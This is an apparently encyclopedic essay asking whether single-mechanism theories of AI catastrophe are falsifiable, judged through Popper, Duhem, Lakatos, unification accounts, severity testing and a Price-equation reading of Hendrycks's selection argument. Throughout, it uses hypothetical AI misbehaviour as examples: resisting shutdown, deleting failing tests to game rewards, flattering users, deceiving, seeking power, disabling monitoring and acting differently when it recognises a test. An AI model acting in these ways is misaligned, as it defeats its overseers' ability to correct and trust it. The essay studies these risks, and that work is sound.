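# Whether single-mechanism theories of advanced AI risk are falsifiable

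## What single-mechanism theories of AI risk claim, and what it means to refute one

Some researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and several of them trace most of the danger to one source, such as the usefulness of power for almost any goal. A theory that does this is a single-mechanism theory of AI risk. The danger is usually misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers intended. It would be gravest in a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Critics complain that these theories are unfalsifiable, meaning that nothing anyone could observe would count against them, which is different from saying that the theories are false.

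Suppose a company releases a chatbot that for years answers politely, refuses to help with crimes and does roughly what users ask. One observer concludes that the training worked. Another replies that a system with hostile goals and enough patience would have behaved the same way, since early misbehaviour would prompt its developers to retrain it or switch it off. Both have read the same transcripts, and another year of good behaviour will not change either observer's mind.

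Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on AI risk, hold that a chatbot's assurances of friendliness are very weak evidence about its internal state. Developers trained the system until it produced such assurances, so it would produce them whatever was going on inside, whether or not it was deliberately deceiving anyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, treat the daily record of millions of people using AI without incident as direct evidence on the other side.

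### Five theories

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a measure stops tracking what it measured once people make it a target. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets higher scores but not necessarily better-educated children. AI developers likewise have to train systems on a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as users' approval. According to the theory, the danger comes from a system capable enough to increase the stand-in without achieving the original aim.

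Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same means, such as resources and self-preservation, are useful for very different goals. A system built to prove theorems and a system built to sell shoes would both do better if they had more computing power and nobody could switch them off. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) states the version that matters for risk, the hypothesis that sufficiently strategic and intelligent planners will by default have incentives to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their other goals.

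Yudkowsky and Soares place the problem earlier, in training itself. In *You Don't Get What You Train For*, a chapter of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare natural selection with gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score. The results of natural selection, such as the human taste for ice cream, would have been hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a mature AI's preferences to be just as hard to predict, and almost certain not to match ours, however its developers train it.

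In the theory of competitive selection, the cause of risk lies outside any single AI system. Companies and armies keep and copy the systems that give them an advantage. This favors traits that help systems spread, and over many rounds, traits such as disregard for human instructions could build up without any developer wanting them.

According to the "hot mess" theory, capable systems fail through inconsistency. It predicts that as systems grow more capable, their behaviour will look less like the pursuit of any one goal, and that the resulting disasters will resemble industrial accidents more than coups. This conflicts with two of the other theories, because a system that pursues no goal consistently would neither consistently seek power nor act on a settled alien preference. Experiments can help test these theories where they make opposite predictions about the same system.

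### Arguments from several premises

Not everyone who worries about AI rests the case on one mechanism. Carlsmith sets out six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works;
- there are strong incentives to build and deploy them;
- building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy;
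- some deployed systems do seek power in ways that cause enormous damage;
- this grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity;
- that outcome is an existential catastrophe, a destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

The probability that all six premises are true is the product of their conditional probabilities. If each is 80 per cent, the product is about 26 per cent. Carlsmith's own rough estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021, and he raised it to above 10 per cent a year later.

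*What are the odds?* (2025) discusses an argument with a similar structure, seen from the side of survival. Humanity has four layers of safety: technical progress stalls, society halts development, the powerful systems turn out aligned, or humans manage to oversee the ones that are not. Doom requires all four to fail:

P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no cultural plateau, given that) × P(no alignment, given both) × P(no oversight, given all three)

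If each layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the probability is about 66 per cent, so someone can accept the form of the argument without being an optimist.

Carlsmith's argument differs from single-mechanism theories in degree. His third and fourth premises rely heavily on instrumental convergence, and a believer in Goodhart's law also has to assume that somebody builds a powerful optimiser and fails to stop it in time. The difference lies in which steps the writer treats as open to doubt. Carlsmith states six premises that a critic can examine, and some of them, such as the claim that strong incentives to deploy such systems exist, can be checked long before any catastrophe. Refuting a premise defeats the argument but doesn't disprove the conclusion, since another argument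 may support it. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* complains that when one route to extinction is ruled out, another appears. A reply to that essay rejects the complaint and, on the charge of unclarity, cites Carlsmith's report as a case that does lay out its premises.

### Popper's criterion

The idea that a theory should rule something out predates the AI debate, and its best-known defender is the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture on his own work, Popper (1957) recalls the Vienna of 1919, where his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler for how much their theories explained. Popper once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to him to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler analysed the case easily, though he had never seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would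 presumably now add this case to that experience.

Popper makes the point with two invented men. One pushes a child into the water to drown it, and the other gives his life trying to save a child. A Freudian can say that the murderer suffered from repression and the rescuer had achieved sublimation. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, so one needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the other that he dared to attempt a rescue. As far as Popper could tell, either theory could account for any human behaviour, and he came to regard this as their weakness.

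Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that the sun bends starlight, so that stars near the sun's edge should appear slightly shifted away from it. The sun's glare normally hides those stars, but during an eclipse astronomers can photograph them and compare the picture with one of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. The risk in this prediction impressed Popper, because before Einstein everybody would have expected a different result, and a clear absence of the effect would have refuted the theory. He concedes in a footnote that classical physics also predicts about half of the effect if light consists of projectiles, so the size of the shift mattered as well as its existence. A risky prediction, in this sense, is one that would probably fail if the theory were false. Popper held that confirmations should count only when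 they come from risky predictions, because anyone who looks for confirmations of a theory will find some.

No number of black ravens can prove that all ravens are black, but a single white one disproves it. Popper's *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems* calls this the asymmetry between verifying and falsifying. Reports of particular events never entail a universal statement, but they can contradict one. "It will rain here tomorrow" therefore counts as empirical, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could refute it. Popper's *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959) defines a theory's potential falsifiers as all the conceivable reports of particular events that it rules out, and calls a theory falsifiable if it has at least one. Nobody needs to have observed a falsifier or expect to observe one. Falsifiability comes in degrees, and Popper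 prefers theories that forbid more.

### The logical form of risk claims

Writers on AI risk make claims of quite different logical shapes, and Popper's criterion treats them differently.

"Some AI will seek power" has the same form as "there are white ravens". It asserts that something exists, without limits of place or time. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, points out that nobody can search the whole world to establish that a thing does not exist, has never existed and never will. Observing a thousand obedient AI systems would not refute the claim, because the next one might seek power. The claim does easily pass the rule Popper was attacking, which required that a statement be verifiable in principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives "unicorns exist" as an example of a statement that passes. But verifying that some AI seeks power could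 tell us almost nothing about extinction, since one small program that grabbed an extra server would be enough to make the claim true.

Existential claims can still be useful when combined with other claims. Popper's example is hafnium, the element with atomic number 72. "There is an element 72" could not be refuted on its own, and chemists failed to find the element until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom, which gave them something definite to look for. The equivalent for AI would be a theory that specifies which kind of training produces power-seeking, under what conditions it appears, and how an observer could recognize it. A deadline also helps, because a claim that something will happen by 2070 can be refuted in 2071. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the claims falsified or confirmed.

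The claim "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies" is universal, and it is falsifiable by Popper's definition because somebody could build one and people could survive. It is also a bold claim, since a single survivor would refute it. However, only building a superintelligence can refute it, and if the claim is true, nobody will be left to record the result. The claim also needs a deadline and a definition of superintelligence, both settled in advance. Without a deadline, a defender can always answer survivors with "not yet", and if the definition is left open, a defender could decide that a machine that had failed to kill anyone was not superintelligent after all. Popper allows people to redefine their terms if they treat the result as a new theory and examine it afresh.

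Laboratories can now test claims of the form "Models trained in way X do Y more often than models trained in way Z." Researchers train two groups of models that differ only in the method, put both through the same scenarios, and count how often each group does Y, such as disabling a monitoring program. Strictly speaking, no finite count contradicts a claim about frequencies, because a fair coin can land heads fifty times in a row. Popper thought that agreed rules of method could settle when to reject such claims, and for any falsification he required a reproducible effect, not a few stray observations. Both are ordinary experimental practice. But a claim of this kind concerns only particular models in particular scenarios, and drawing a conclusion about the fate of humanity from it requires further assumptions.

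### Why a failed prediction never refutes a principle alone

Those further assumptions complicate every test, even good ones. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of this problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, using an experiment that many thought decisive. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. In the nineteenth century, Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem agrees that something in Newton's system was wrong. But the prediction depended on several hypotheses besides the projectile one, including assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, and the measurement could not show which of them was false. He thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a projectile theory that agreed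 with Foucault's result. He compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the seat of an illness from the state of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel.

*Five Duhemian Theses* (1975) separates two claims here: that physicists can only ever test a group of hypotheses, and that a failed test does not indicate which member of the group to change. In symbols, let T be the theory, A₁ to Aₙ the auxiliary assumptions (the further claims needed to derive an observable prediction from a theory) and O the predicted observation:

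- If T and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
- O does not happen.
- So T is false, or at least one of A₁ to Aₙ is false.

A researcher might use the theory of instrumental convergence to predict that a model with a long-running task will resist being shut down, then test this and find that the model complies. The theory may be wrong, but the prediction also assumed that the model had a goal reaching beyond the current conversation, understood what shutdown would mean for that goal, saw some way of resisting that might work, and did not recognise the scenario as a test and behave accordingly. If any one of these assumptions was false, that could explain the result. Resistance would also be ambiguous, because the model may have been following a badly worded instruction to finish the task at all costs, or imitating one of the many stories about rebellious computers in its training data.

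Popper had read Duhem and accepted that conclusive disproof is impossible. He responded with a rule that a defender may add an auxiliary assumption after a failed prediction only if it makes the whole system easier to refute. Otherwise the change is ad hoc, meaning that it saves the theory from the failed prediction without adding a new testable one. (Imre Lakatos, a later philosopher of science, extended the idea from single changes to whole series of theories.) The explanation "The model complied because it recognised the test" could be either kind of change. If its defender goes on to predict that compliance will drop as researchers make the scenario more realistic, the explanation becomes a new hypothesis, which may fail. If the defender predicts nothing further, the explanation is ad hoc, and the theory rules out less than it did before.

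### Four different charges

People who call a theory of AI risk "unfalsifiable" may mean any of four things, and the right reply depends on which.

Critics who call a theory of AI risk unfalsifiable may mean that no conceivable observation could contradict it, even in principle. This is true of the claim "some AI will seek power" when it stands alone with no date attached. The flaw is in the claim's logical form, and it is less damning than it sounds. Popper insisted that a theory without falsifiers can still be meaningful and important, and he thought nearly all scientific theories grew out of myths that nobody could test at first. But evidence cannot support such a theory, so neither six years without an incident nor an incident in the seventh would confirm it.

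Critics who call a theory of AI risk unfalsifiable often mean that nobody can test it in practice. "If anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies" would be falsified if someone built superintelligence and people survived, but no sane person would run that test. Barnett and colleagues mean something like this when they call a theory that predicts nothing about earlier systems "functionally unfalsifiable". The useful reply is to derive consequences for systems that already exist. Whether each theory has such consequences is a logical and empirical question that the absence of superintelligence doesn't settle.

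A theory can also avoid refutation by being vague. Popper argued that astrologers protected their forecasts by wording them so loosely that they could hardly fail. A prediction that AI systems will "seek power" risks the same fault until somebody decides whether asking for more computing time counts, or flattering a user into relying on the model. Without that decision, the forecaster can choose afterwards what counted, even if the prediction comes with a date. The remedy is to agree beforehand which observations would mean that the theory has failed. Popper thought no observation could really support a theory without such an agreement.

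Finally, some critics mean that the theory is false. This charge is incompatible with the first, because evidence can't have disproved a claim that no evidence could disprove. But a critic can make the two charges against different versions of a theory, as Popper did with Marxism. He argued that its early predictions about the coming social revolution were testable and failed, and that its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. To make both charges against a theory of AI risk, a critic has to produce the earlier version, with its wording and date, and show what changed.

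## When one explanation for many cases is informative

A single-mechanism theory of AI risk is meant to explain many different failures by one principle. Popper distrusted Adler's psychological theory, which had a similar aim, because no child's case ever counted against it. But Newton also explained many phenomena with a few laws, and this isn't considered a flaw in his theory. Several philosophers have tried to explain how the two cases differ, and their answers apply to theories of AI risk with little change.

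### Explanation as unification

Water turns to steam when heated because the heat gives its molecules enough energy to overcome their attraction to one another. This explanation seems to help, although it only relates the behaviour of water to the behaviour of molecules, which may be just as puzzling. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, asked what we gain by explaining one in terms of the other.

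Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a collection of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Physicists can use those laws to derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the theory did only this, Friedman says, it would replace one brute fact with another. But the same laws also yield Graham's law, on how fast gases diffuse, and (within limits) the amount of heat it takes to warm a gas. Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies follow from them too. Physicists who used to accept all of these as separate facts can now accept one. For Friedman, the essence of scientific explanation is that it reduces the number of independent facts we have to take as given.

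Joining laws with "and" reduces the number of statements, but "Gases obey the Boyle-Charles law and Graham's law" entails both laws without explaining either. Friedman therefore counts claims that can be accepted independently, meaning that some grounds sufficient for accepting one are not sufficient for accepting the other. The joined sentence still counts as two such claims. On his first definition, a law explains another if it entails the other and replaces its own independently acceptable consequences with fewer claims. Newton's mechanics meets both conditions, while the joined sentence meets only the first.

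The word "misalignment" can work like that "and". Suppose one model flatters its users and another deletes the tests that its code keeps failing. Merely calling both models misaligned leaves two facts to explain. If both habits came from one feature of training, so that changing it would remove both, there would be only one fact to explain.

### Patterns that fit anything

Friedman's way of counting ran into technical difficulties. Kitcher (1981), in *Explanatory Unification*, developed a different version, in which science unifies by repeatedly using the same patterns of argument. A pattern is a template with blanks and rules for what may fill them. Roland (2008), in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier*, gives one of Kitcher's toy examples. Two groups of organisms descend from a common ancestor that had a heritable trait, and nothing intervened to change the trait, so both groups have it.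 Biologists can fill in "cats", "dogs" and "suckling their young", then reuse the template for other animals and traits.

Kitcher (1989), in *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, ranks sets of argument patterns by their unifying power. A set ranks higher the more conclusions it yields, the fewer patterns it contains, and the more stringent those patterns are, meaning the harder it is for an argument to fit them. Stringency is needed because any argument would fit a pattern that made no demands.

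The extreme case is the pattern "P, therefore P", which yields every accepted fact as a conclusion and explains nothing. Requiring stringency is not enough to rule it out, because Kitcher noticed that someone could rig the filling rules so that a set of such patterns looks as stringent as real science, which he called spurious unification. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers 2011) quotes and criticises his 1981 remedy, which is to loosen the filling rules and check what can then be derived. If a pattern with looser rules would let us derive any sentence whatever, it never unified anything, because its own vocabulary was "idling" and placed no constraint on what could go in the blanks.

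The explanation "The system did X because it was optimising something that X would serve" can fit opposite behaviours. Whether X is seizing a server or leaving it alone, somebody can think of a goal that X would serve, so the word "optimising" adds nothing. It adds some information if the theorist has to identify the goal without looking at X, for instance from records of what the developers rewarded, and then derive what the system will do in a situation it has not yet faced.

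Kitcher also requires anyone who uses a pattern to accept every derivation it yields from accepted facts. Someone who uses a pattern to explain the path of Mars but rejects the same derivation for Venus has an incoherent view of explanation. So a theorist who explains one model's resistance to shutdown by the usefulness of survival must also account for the models that had goals to finish but shut down when asked. Either the pattern gives the wrong answer for those models, or it has a further condition that the theorist should state.

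Gijsbers argues that Kitcher's remedy is both too strict and too lax. It rules out some good explanations, such as that a rose is red because John planted it and John plants only red roses. It also allows the pattern "x is bigger than the moon, therefore x is bigger than the moon". This pattern is as empty as "P, therefore P", but it passes because it can't yield every sentence, only those saying that something is bigger than the moon. Failing Kitcher's test is therefore a bad sign for a theory, but passing it doesn't establish much.

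Roland's counterexample is harder to answer. He puts "God willed that" in front of every premise in science's best explanations and adds the premise "Whatever God wills obtains". The new set has the same number of patterns, which are equally hard to fit and yield the same conclusions. It arguably unifies better, because all its patterns share a premise form. Roland argues that Kitcher has no principled basis for the natural objection that God plays no causal role here. On Kitcher's view, we learn which causes exist from the best set of patterns, and the dispute is over which set is best.

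A theory of AI risk can be added to an existing explanation without making it more informative. Suppose engineers find that a model deleted failing tests because its reward depended only on how many of the remaining tests passed. That explains the deletion, and adding that the model did it "because of instrumental convergence" is informative only if it changes what we should expect of other models, or of this one once the engineers fix the reward.

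Gijsbers finds a more promising method in the work of Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert. They subtract points from a theory for each basic hypothesis it adds, and add points for each observation that we no longer have to take as basic. They subtract more for a complex hypothesis than for a simple one, and more for any hypothesis than they add for a single observation, so a theory invented to explain one fact always has a negative score. "P, therefore P" gains no points. Schurz and Lambert don't set exact weights, so their method can't always determine which of two theories scores higher, but each extra assumption still counts against a theory.

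### Neptune and Vulcan

These accounts judge a theory as it stands at one time. Imre Lakatos also considered how its defenders respond when its predictions fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) describes this approach as a radical revision of Popper's criterion. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) appraises whole series of theories, or research programmes. Each has a hard core of principles that its supporters have decided to keep and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. An adjustment is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts a fact that nobody expected, and empirically progressive if observations then confirm at least some of those predictions. A programme is degenerating if its adjustments only accommodate results that are already known.

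By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path predicted by Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept the theory, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it would have to be. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle pointed the Berlin telescope at the position Le Verrier had given him and found Neptune within a degree of it. The assumption of an extra planet rescued Newton's theory from a failed prediction, but it differed from the rescues Popper warned against because astronomers could test it by looking in a specific place.

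Le Verrier tried again with Mercury. The long axis of its orbit slowly turns, and in 1859 he reported that it turned slightly faster than the pull of the known planets could explain. (The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree.) He proposed another unseen planet, closer to the sun, which became known as Vulcan. An amateur astronomer reported seeing it, and others searched for decades, during eclipses and on the dates when it should have crossed the sun's face, but no sighting was confirmed. In 1915 Einstein derived the extra 43 arcseconds from general relativity, without another planet.

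When Le Verrier proposed Vulcan, the hypothesis was as good as the one that led to Neptune, since it also predicted where astronomers would find a planet. It would have degenerated if each failed search had been explained by making the planet smaller or darker, with no further predictions. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos imagines a physicist who finds a planet departing from its predicted path. The physicist blames an unseen planet, then a cloud of dust that hides it, then a magnetic field that disturbs the satellite sent to find the cloud. Newton's theory survives every time, which is Duhem's problem again, so it matters what each new assumption predicts.

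When an AI model behaves well, defenders of the theory often reply that it isn't yet capable enough to misbehave in the way the theory describes. This reply could be tested, as the proposal that Neptune existed was, if they specified the necessary capability level on an existing measure and the first signs of misbehavior, then waited for a model to reach that level. Lakatos's terms describe a theory's record to date, but they don't set a point at which to abandon it. He allowed that a degenerating programme might recover, and that its supporters could reasonably stay with it as long as they were open about its record.

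### Whether the test could have caught the error

A smoke alarm with a flat battery stays silent whether or not the house is on fire, so its silence is no evidence of safety. The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo bases her account of evidence on this idea. According to Mayo (2024), we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed if it was. That probability is the test's severity. In *Statistical Science and Philosophy of Science* (2014), Mayo also states a weaker version, in which data that agree with a hypothesis are no evidence for it if the test would very probably have produced agreement that good even if the hypothesis were false.

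The severity of a test depends on the whole procedure, including how the researchers chose which results to report. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, lists data dredging, multiple testing and cherry-picking among the practices that often lead people to infer effects that aren't there.

Suppose a researcher believes that a model tends to resist shutdown, tests it in twenty scenarios, and publishes the most striking transcript. Suppose also that a model with no such tendency would still appear to resist in 10 per cent of scenarios, through confusion or bad instructions. The chance that such a model would produce at least one transcript of apparent resistance is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The researcher's claim has therefore passed a test that it had only a 12 per cent chance of failing if it was false. Now suppose the researcher had used the same model and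 scenarios but said beforehand that only six or more cases out of twenty would count as support. A model without the tendency would reach six about 1 per cent of the time, so the claim would have had about a 99 per cent chance of failing if it was false.

The calculation depends on the 10 per cent figure, which has to be estimated, for example from a comparison model that had different training. Many published demonstrations of AI misbehaviour are hard to judge because the reader doesn't know how many scenarios the researchers tried first. Reassuring results can have the same weakness, as the polite chatbot's transcripts did.

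Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, distinguishes well-tested claims from probable ones. Someone can consistently think it very likely, on general grounds, that a future AI system will cause a disaster, and still agree that nobody has severely tested the claim. Much of the argument about falsifiability comes from treating these two judgements as one.

### The cost of allowing for everything

Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in, get a similar result from arithmetic. Suppose an experiment has ten possible outcomes. Theory A gives its favourite a probability of 0.5 and divides the other 0.5 equally among the remaining nine, which comes to about 0.056 each. Theory B gives every outcome 0.1. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what happened under one theory, divided by its probability under the other:

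- If A's favourite occurs, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1, or 5 to 1 for A.
- If any other outcome occurs, it is 0.1 / 0.056, or 1.8 to 1 against A.

Ratios from independent experiments multiply. Three successes for A give 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1. Someone who first thought A was twenty times less likely than B would now think A was about six times more likely.

B allows for every outcome, so no result could contradict it. The evidence still favours A, because A made a more specific prediction that turned out to be correct. Wrong predictions do count against A, and three in a row would leave it almost 6 to 1 behind. But over a long series of experiments, A gains on B as long as the outcome it favours occurs more than about 27 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent it predicts.

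A theory accused of explaining everything is usually worse off than B, whose probabilities are at least stated. If its defender says after every outcome that the theory led us to expect it, the defender is in effect giving each outcome a probability of about 0.5. With ten possible outcomes, those probabilities add up to 5, but they have to add up to 1. (The same constraint lies behind conservation of expected evidence, the rule that if one result would support a theory, its absence has to count against it.) Asking for the probabilities before the experiment exposes the problem.

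This calculation has two limits when applied to theories of AI risk. First, "power is useful for almost any goal" doesn't imply a specific probability, so two people who both believe it might give quite different odds that a particular model will copy itself to another server. The ratio is therefore calculated from one person's version of the theory, and it supports the theory itself only if that version follows from it. Second, experiments on AI are often less independent than they look. If three laboratories run the same scenario on three versions of one model, the second and third results may mostly repeat the first, and the true ratio could be nearer to 5 than to 125.

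### When unification counts as evidence

Under that arithmetic, a theory gets no extra support for covering many different facts. Wayne Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) showed that such support could come from unification, which he defines as the extent to which a theory makes one fact informative about another.

Suppose theory H traces cheating on coding tests and flattering users to one cause, so that a model does both or neither, while theory K gives them unrelated causes. Under both theories, the next model has a 0.5 chance of cheating and a 0.5 chance of flattering. Learning only that it cheats, or only that it flatters, therefore favours neither theory. But the chance that it does both is 0.5 under H and 0.25 under K, so finding both habits favours H by 2 to 1. Finding that the model does one but not the other would refute H.

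Myrvold's general result, with support measured on a logarithmic scale, is that

support from E₁ and E₂ together = support from E₁ + support from E₂ + U

where U is the amount by which the theory increases the information that E₁ and E₂ carry about each other. U can be negative. His historical example is Copernicus. In Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at rest, the apparent path of each planet happens to include a component that keeps time with the sun. If the earth orbits the sun, that component is the earth's own motion as seen from the earth, and an astronomer who has found its period for Mars already knows it for Jupiter.

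In a 2004 reply, Marc Lange objected that unification of this kind is both too easy and too difficult for a theory to achieve. It might be too easy because the bare hypothesis "models either cheat and flatter or do neither" makes the two facts as informative about each other as they could be, without explaining why they occur together. In *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2017), Myrvold distinguished theories that make facts informative about each other from theories that trace facts to a common origin. He concluded that for a Bayesian only the first kind of unification adds support of its own. Single-mechanism theories of AI risk mostly offer the second kind, tracing many failures to a common origin. According to Myrvold's result, a theory gains no extra support from the common origin unless it also leads us to expect the failures to appear and disappear together.

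Gijsbers has a different worry, that unification can get causes backwards. If we know the sun's position, we can calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. So even if cheating and flattery did occur together, this would not show that a theory had found their cause, because a third factor might produce both. Roland adds that an enthusiast for unity may impose it on a world that doesn't have it. The failures of AI systems could have several causes, as house fires do.

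A unifying theory therefore seems to deserve extra credit for predicting correlations that its rivals didn't, but not just for covering many cases.

### Natural selection and the charge of tautology

Some principles are useful even though they rule out no observations by themselves. Natural selection is the best-known example. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", and Darwin adopted it. If "the fittest" just means the organisms that survive, the phrase is a tautology that no fossil could contradict. Popper once called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory, but in a 1977 lecture he retracted what he had said about natural selection.

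Part of the reply is that biologists and philosophers commonly use "fitness" to mean an organism's expected success in leaving offspring, given its traits and surroundings, rather than its actual success. If lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor wasn't fitter. In this sense, fitter organisms can leave fewer descendants, although this becomes very unlikely in a large population.

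The rest of the reply comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose *The Units of Selection* (1970) gives three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population must differ from one another, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in these respects. If a population meets all three conditions, its make-up will tend to change. That conditional statement is close to a truth of logic, but whether a particular population meets the conditions is a question of fact. For example, a colony of genetically identical bacteria with no mutations would not meet them.

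Natural selection is in this sense a framework, a general principle that yields predictions only through specific models, which can be wrong. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton considered insects whose young mate where they hatched, before the daughters fly off. When few mothers lay eggs in one place, their sons mostly compete with their own brothers, so a mother does better to have more daughters. In the simplest version of Hamilton's model, the share of sons with n mothers should be (n − 1)/2n, which is 25 per cent for two mothers and 37.5 per cent for four. A fall in the share of sons as the number of mothers rose would have contradicted the model, but Edward Allen Herre (1985) found that in fig wasps the share rises as more mothers lay in the same fig.

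David Lack's model of clutch size predicted less accurately. Lack proposed that selection would lead birds to lay the number of eggs that produces the most surviving young. But the great tits of Wytham Woods, near Oxford, usually lay eight or nine eggs, and Mark Boyce and Christopher Perrins (1987) calculated that about twelve would produce more survivors. Biologists did not reject natural selection because of this mismatch. One proposed explanation was that raising a large brood leaves the parents less able to breed later. This explanation also made a new prediction, that birds with chicks added to their nests would do worse in following years. Lars Gustafsson and William Sutherland (1988) moved chicks between the nests of collared flycatchers and found such a cost, which supported the explanation.

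Biologists trust the framework of natural selection because it has a long record of models like these, some of which succeeded when they could easily have failed. A framework without such a record may still be true, but its users can't justify the same trust by pointing out that natural selection is also unfalsifiable in the abstract.

### What Hendrycks's selection argument forbids

The theory of competitive selection applies natural selection directly to AI agents. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that these agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Developers will produce many different agents, new agents will resemble earlier ones because developers copy and adapt what worked, and competition will decide which agents people keep. Hendrycks concludes that the most successful agents will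 probably have undesirable traits. He expects them to take over human roles, deceive others and gain power, because selfish agents usually have an advantage over agents that sacrifice their interests for another species.

Lewontin's conditions could fail for AI. If one developer supplied a single model to everybody, for example, there would be very little variation to select from. If the conditions do hold, it follows only that AI populations will change in favour of whatever gets agents copied, which is compatible with agents becoming more obedient every year. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this objection in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) by comparing AI development to domestication. The people who bred wolves into dogs selected for docility, and customers may well prefer AI agents that do what they say. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that agents which reproduced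 without human supervision could be very dangerous.

So the argument needs a premise about which traits spread, and that premise can be tested. An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows what to measure. Let z be the rate at which an agent disregards instructions, and w the number of copies or successors it leaves. The change in the average rate from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

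where a bar marks an average. The first term is the effect of selection, and it is positive if the agents that disregard instructions more are also the ones that spread more. The second term is the effect of differences between agents and their successors. In biology those differences are often small and undirected. In AI, developers make them on purpose.

Suppose two agents have equal shares of the market. One disregards instructions in 2 per cent of tasks and the other in 4 per cent, so the average is 3 per cent. If the less obedient agent is more profitable and its share grows to two-thirds, that alone would raise the average to 3.33 per cent. But if both developers also halve the rate in their next version, the average falls to 1.67 per cent, even though selection favoured disobedience throughout.

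A falling rate of misbehaviour therefore doesn't refute Hendrycks's argument, and a rising rate wouldn't confirm it, since careless retraining could also cause a rise. It would count against his argument if, among agents of similar price and ability, the more obedient ones consistently gained users, or if disregard for instructions were no more common in fiercely competitive markets than in sheltered ones. Researchers could make both comparisons with existing kinds of systems if they had usage data and an independent measure of obedience. Doing so well would be hard, because companies keep much of the usage data private and an agent might hide its disregard for instructions.

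Hendrycks could accept an unfavourable result and reply that selection will eventually dominate, once agents act with less supervision. That would be a reasonable amendment if it came with a prediction about how the selection term changes as supervision decreases. As it stands, the general argument rules out very little. It is a fairly good framework, though, because a few lines of algebra and some data are enough to build a falsifiable model from it.

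### A checklist for single-mechanism theories

A theorist should be able to answer five questions before anyone runs the experiment.

- To which systems does the theory apply, and from what level of capability? If selection matters only for agents that compete with little supervision, its defenders should say how little.
- Which outcomes does it forbid, or at least make improbable? "AI populations will change" forbids almost nothing, and "the less obedient of two otherwise similar agents will gain users" forbids a good deal.
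- Which auxiliary assumptions does the prediction need, and did the theorist write them down before seeing the result? Assumptions about whether a model knew it was in a test are the ones that people most often add afterwards.
- Which rival theory predicts something else? Domestication is a rival to Hendrycks's argument because it gives the selection term the opposite sign. If no rival disagrees about an experiment, its result can't favour anyone.
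- Does the theory predict a quantity, or failing that a direction? Even "more of this trait where competition is stronger" can turn out to be wrong.

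## The case that the theories fit whatever happens

Critics think that the best-known theorists of AI risk have mostly left such questions unanswered. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a communications strategy aimed at shutting down the development of the most advanced AI. Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied in an online comment that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused, while he put it below 20.

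Barnett argued that anyone confident enough in their model of the world to make sweeping claims about the end should almost certainly be able to use it to predict something new about the years before the end, which others could then check. In twenty years, as far as he knew, MIRI had made no major prediction that evidence later confirmed.

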